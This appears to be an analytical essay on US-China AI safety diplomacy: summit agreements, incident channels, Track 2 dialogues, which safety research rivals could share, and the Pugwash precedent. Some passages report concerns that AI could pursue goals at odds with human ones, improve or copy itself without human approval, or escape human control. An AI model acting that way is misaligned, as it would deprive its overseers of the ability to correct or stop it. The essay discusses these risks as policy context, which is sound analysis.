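The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk more about the dangers of AI even as joint papers and student exchanges have declined. In 2026 their leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep people involved in military decisions. They have published almost no details. One argument for protecting research ties is that scientists who know each other will have to work out those details, and separation is leaving fewer of them.

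### What cooperation would consist of

Cooperation on AI safety could consist of a shared account of the risks, common tests of what models can do, warnings when something goes wrong, and ways to check that the other side is keeping its promises. Each needs a different amount of personal trust.

A shared account of the risks needs the least cooperation, because scientists can base it on published work. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed and had the final say over the text. The United States and China took part in the first version, in 2024.

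Anyone can run a published test on a model that is already on the market. Testing a model before its release takes more trust, because the developer has to give outsiders access, and few companies would do that for a rival country's scientists.

Officials can set up a warning channel without scientists, but the other side still has to believe the warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American AI agent damages a Chinese power network, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington sends a message calling it an accident. It would always send that message after an accident, but it might also send it after half of all attacks, as a cover story. The message therefore raises the chance of an accident from 50 percent to only 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or 67 percent. If engineers from both countries could compare records well enough that only one attack in ten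 could pass as an accident, the chance would be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 91 percent. Engineers who had worked together before would know which records to ask for.

Both sides must trust the tools used to verify an agreement, even though verification is meant to make trust between them unnecessary. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. This Joint Verification Experiment helped advance arms control agreements, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

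### What the two governments have agreed

| Date | Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, near San Francisco | Agreement to hold talks |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | First talks, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi, Busan | No AI talks arranged |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold a dialogue |
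| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Regular dialogue and a warning channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Spoken understanding on military decisions |

In Geneva, American officials raised China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. The two sides planned further rounds but held none before President Biden left office.

According to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the statement also promised to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the published wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. A military could use AI to detect incoming missiles and still comply, as long as a person decided whether to fire back.

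The agreement Trump and Xi reached in Busan in 2025 was mostly about trade, although Xi named AI as one area where the two countries could cooperate. Officials planned the first AI talks under Trump for September 2026, more than two years after the Geneva talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Trump and Xi had agreed to those talks in Beijing that May, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing. On the flight home, Trump said they had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who leads American dealings with China, promised a protocol to "make sure nonstate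 actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Such a protocol seems unlikely to work for open-weight models, since nonstate actors can already download them.

Beijing had its own reasons to want rules. One specialist in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought Chinese officials feared American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed.

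In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump's officials use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so the name doesn't limit the talks to machines cleverer than people. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not explain which incidents would count (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 17 November neither had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still valued the summit's new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

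The White House had promised another session of the dialogue by November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But his announcement after the leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later was about war.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the understanding in two ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. Only the first version would cover a single drone choosing a target. No written statement after the meeting included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the two governments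 did not settle the question in writing. The Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person could then take part in every decision but approve whatever the machine suggested. Liao also said there were too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error might start or widen a war. Scholars from both countries could write such scenarios together without using secret information.

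### The Qiushi essay and the Paris Call

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This might happen in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post.

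The essay is good evidence that senior Party circles take the risk seriously enough to discuss it in public, but weaker evidence about policy. Some readers take it as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing development. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match people but not to go far beyond them. If so, they would worry less than their American counterparts about losing control of it. Still, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported two months earlier that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that American researchers describe.

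Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron of France organised on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publication of test results in a standard format, and better sharing of information about serious incidents. Washington and Beijing say they want to discuss much the same things with each other.

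Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine government signatories, though early reports counted six: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but none were Chinese. The promises are loose. Developers agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak.

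The absence of both countries from the French initiative is weak evidence of decoupling. Bessent joined the video call, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, so Washington was willing to listen. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which is reason enough not to sign. The American government took part only at working level in another multilateral AI meeting in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. China has often signed such texts, including the declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, so its absence this time may not mean much either.

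### Unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, and talks between scholars, companies or former officials Track 2. The Track 2 talks on AI safety began before most of the official ones and have gone into more detail.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The group met in England in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025. In Beijing, the participants proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice, they recommended joint research on verification, which governments had barely addressed. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published after the Venice meeting, called the consensus reached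 there the most substantive so far.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation run by Brian Tse, works between the two communities all year. Its English reports on Chinese safety research help foreigners who can't read the originals. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the first International AI Safety Reports. In 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, so Concordia's work reaches Chinese developers as well as foreign readers.

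On 18 and 19 May 2026, days after Trump left Beijing, scientists met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Five of the 14 people on the steering committee work for Chinese organisations, according to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). They include Yao, Tse and Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The committee also has a member from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American AI companies.

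These meetings show that scientists can still agree on a text while their governments compete. Their influence is harder to judge, because the contributors in Singapore spoke only for themselves and companies are not bound by red lines that professors draw. The same few people also keep appearing. Yao signed the statements from all three of the first Dialogues, according to FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and he and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, also advise the International AI Safety Report. Relying on so few people makes the channel easy to organise, but it could be lost if some of them stopped taking part.

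### Which research could rivals share?

Scientists who want to cooperate on safety face the objection that the results may help the other side build stronger AI. Bucknall and colleagues examined four kinds of safety research to see where this objection is strongest. For each kind, they considered whether the work might speed up AI development everywhere, help the rival more than the country sharing it, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to commit sabotage.

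| Research area | Example | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a partner hides a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | A country steers the standard in its own favour |
| Infrastructure | Running a shared computing centre for safety research | A partner uses it to build stronger AI or plants a hidden flaw |
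| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testers reveal how to get the most out of a model, or need access to secret systems |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" (2025) concludes that rivals would find verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, because that work reveals less. Someone evaluating a model tries to discover what it can do, while someone verifying a claim only checks what the developer has already stated. A tool that confirms how much computing power a company used would give a rival little help in building a better model.

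Sharing evaluations is riskier because good testers try to bring out a model's full ability, and the methods they find can also make the model more capable. Researchers found, for example, that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". A similar method for designing cyberattacks would help attackers as well as testers. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still share tests on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model gives false or biased answers.

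A partner could sabotage a verification tool by building in a hidden way to pass the check while breaking the agreement. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Exposing secrets is harder to avoid, since some tools would require detailed knowledge of the chips they monitor. Technological decoupling makes this worse. If most advanced data centres used Nvidia chips, one design might work for all of them, but Chinese data centres increasingly use Huawei's. Engineers would therefore need either a separate tool for each type of chip or one that works independently of the chip, as some researchers have proposed.

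By this analysis, the two governments could fill some of the gaps in their own agreements at low risk. Defining an incident and deciding what each side must report are matters of protocol and reveal nothing about how a model works. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing models before release is riskier, because general procedures would be safe to share but the actual tests for dangerous skills might not be.

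The ranking comes from expert judgement, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area. All of them listed affiliations in Europe or North America, and Chinese scientists might rank the areas differently. They might worry more about data centre inspections, for instance, because American officials could use the findings to tighten chip controls.

### The Pugwash precedent

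Scientists opened a similar channel during the Cold War. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 scientists, including Americans, Soviets and the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The meetings continued through the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War, and in 1995 the Pugwash conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped found them.

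Their best-known technical contribution was to the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Neither side trusted the other not to test underground, and Moscow regarded foreign inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations that could detect explosions without foreign staff. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. This reduced the technical disagreement, but the political dispute over how many inspections to allow remained, and the treaty the two governments signed in 1963 left out underground tests.

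The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI has several weaknesses. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, but private companies own the most advanced AI models. Some of the Americans at Pugwash had advised their government or helped to build the bomb, while many of the professors who attend the AI dialogues have never worked on an unreleased model. A seismometer can detect a large nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but nobody can detect the training of a model as reliably from that distance. Nuclear scientists also agreed on what a bomb would do, whereas AI researchers still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

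Pugwash was also valuable because Soviet and American scientists had so few other ways to meet. Chinese and American researchers still share conferences, journals and former students, so one more meeting adds less, though it would add more if those ties kept shrinking. Lost ties can take decades to restore. Chinese scientists stopped attending Pugwash in the early 1960s, as relations with Moscow broke down, and did not return until 1985.

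### Do safety agreements depend on research ties?

The argument that a serious US-China agreement on AI depends on scientific ties has three steps. Such an agreement needs verification, because neither government will limit its own companies on a promise alone. Verification needs tools that experts on both sides have examined and accept. Those experts need experience of working together, which decoupling takes away. The last step is the weakest, since the two governments could appoint their own specialists and let them get to know each other during the negotiations. The Soviet and American teams that measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 were mostly government scientists, and few had worked in the other country.

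Some critics think that contact does harm, because safety research can make models more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, can improve both its behaviour and its performance. This is a good reason to choose topics carefully, as Bucknall and colleagues propose, but a poor reason to avoid cooperating on protocols and definitions.

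A government could also use talks to stall. A country that is behind might offer a dialogue to delay new chip controls, and the leader might use one to look responsible while it speeds ahead. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai expected the 2026 dialogue to lean towards trade questions, including export controls, which would give the two sides a chance to bargain over them. So far the talks have not visibly slowed Washington down. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent said that their understanding would not affect competition between the two countries.

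Others doubt that safety depends on contact at all, because researchers publish much of their safety work. Chinese readers follow Western writing on the subject closely, and a developer in Hangzhou can apply a published technique without meeting its inventor. Publication is less useful for learning about incidents, because companies seldom publish full accounts of accidents in their own laboratories or of tests their models nearly failed, and a warning channel would have to carry that information.

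The best evidence that governments can bargain without scholarly ties comes from 2026, when the United States and China reached agreements while American universities were cutting links with Chinese institutions under pressure from the Pentagon. Trade officials did much of the negotiating. Bessent set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Fudan researchers thought this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel, whereas the first round of talks had followed the habits of science diplomacy. But the negotiators have produced only a list of subjects and a line of communication. They left out mostly technical matters, such as the definition of an incident.

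Little evidence shows that decoupling caused this thin record. Biden and Xi first put AI on a summit agenda in 2023, about five years after the separation began, so there is no earlier period of close official cooperation on AI to compare with the present. The governments also agreed to more as research ties weakened, the opposite of what one would expect if decoupling were the cause. This doesn't show that separation helped, because AI became far more powerful over the same years, which gave both governments a stronger reason to talk.

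Rivalry alone could explain the lack of detail. In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as valuable in their competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Governments with excellent scholarly ties would face the same problem. The American government's dislike of international regulation would also have limited any agreement.

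Joint research on AI safety continued through the early years of separation. China became the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers in 2017 and kept that position through 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data. But American researchers did most of their safety work without foreign partners, so even a complete break with China would have affected only a small part of it. The data end too early to show the effects of the chip controls or of the bans that American officials drafted in 2026.

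Separation may do more harm later, when the people who now run the unofficial channels retire. Yao earned two doctorates in the United States and taught there for almost three decades before moving to Tsinghua University in 2004. Zhang Ya-Qin also has an American doctorate and spent years at Microsoft. They learned how American scientists work when both governments encouraged such exchanges. A Chinese student who might have gone to an American laboratory in 2018 but did not would now be starting a career, and is unlikely to lead such talks until the 2040s.
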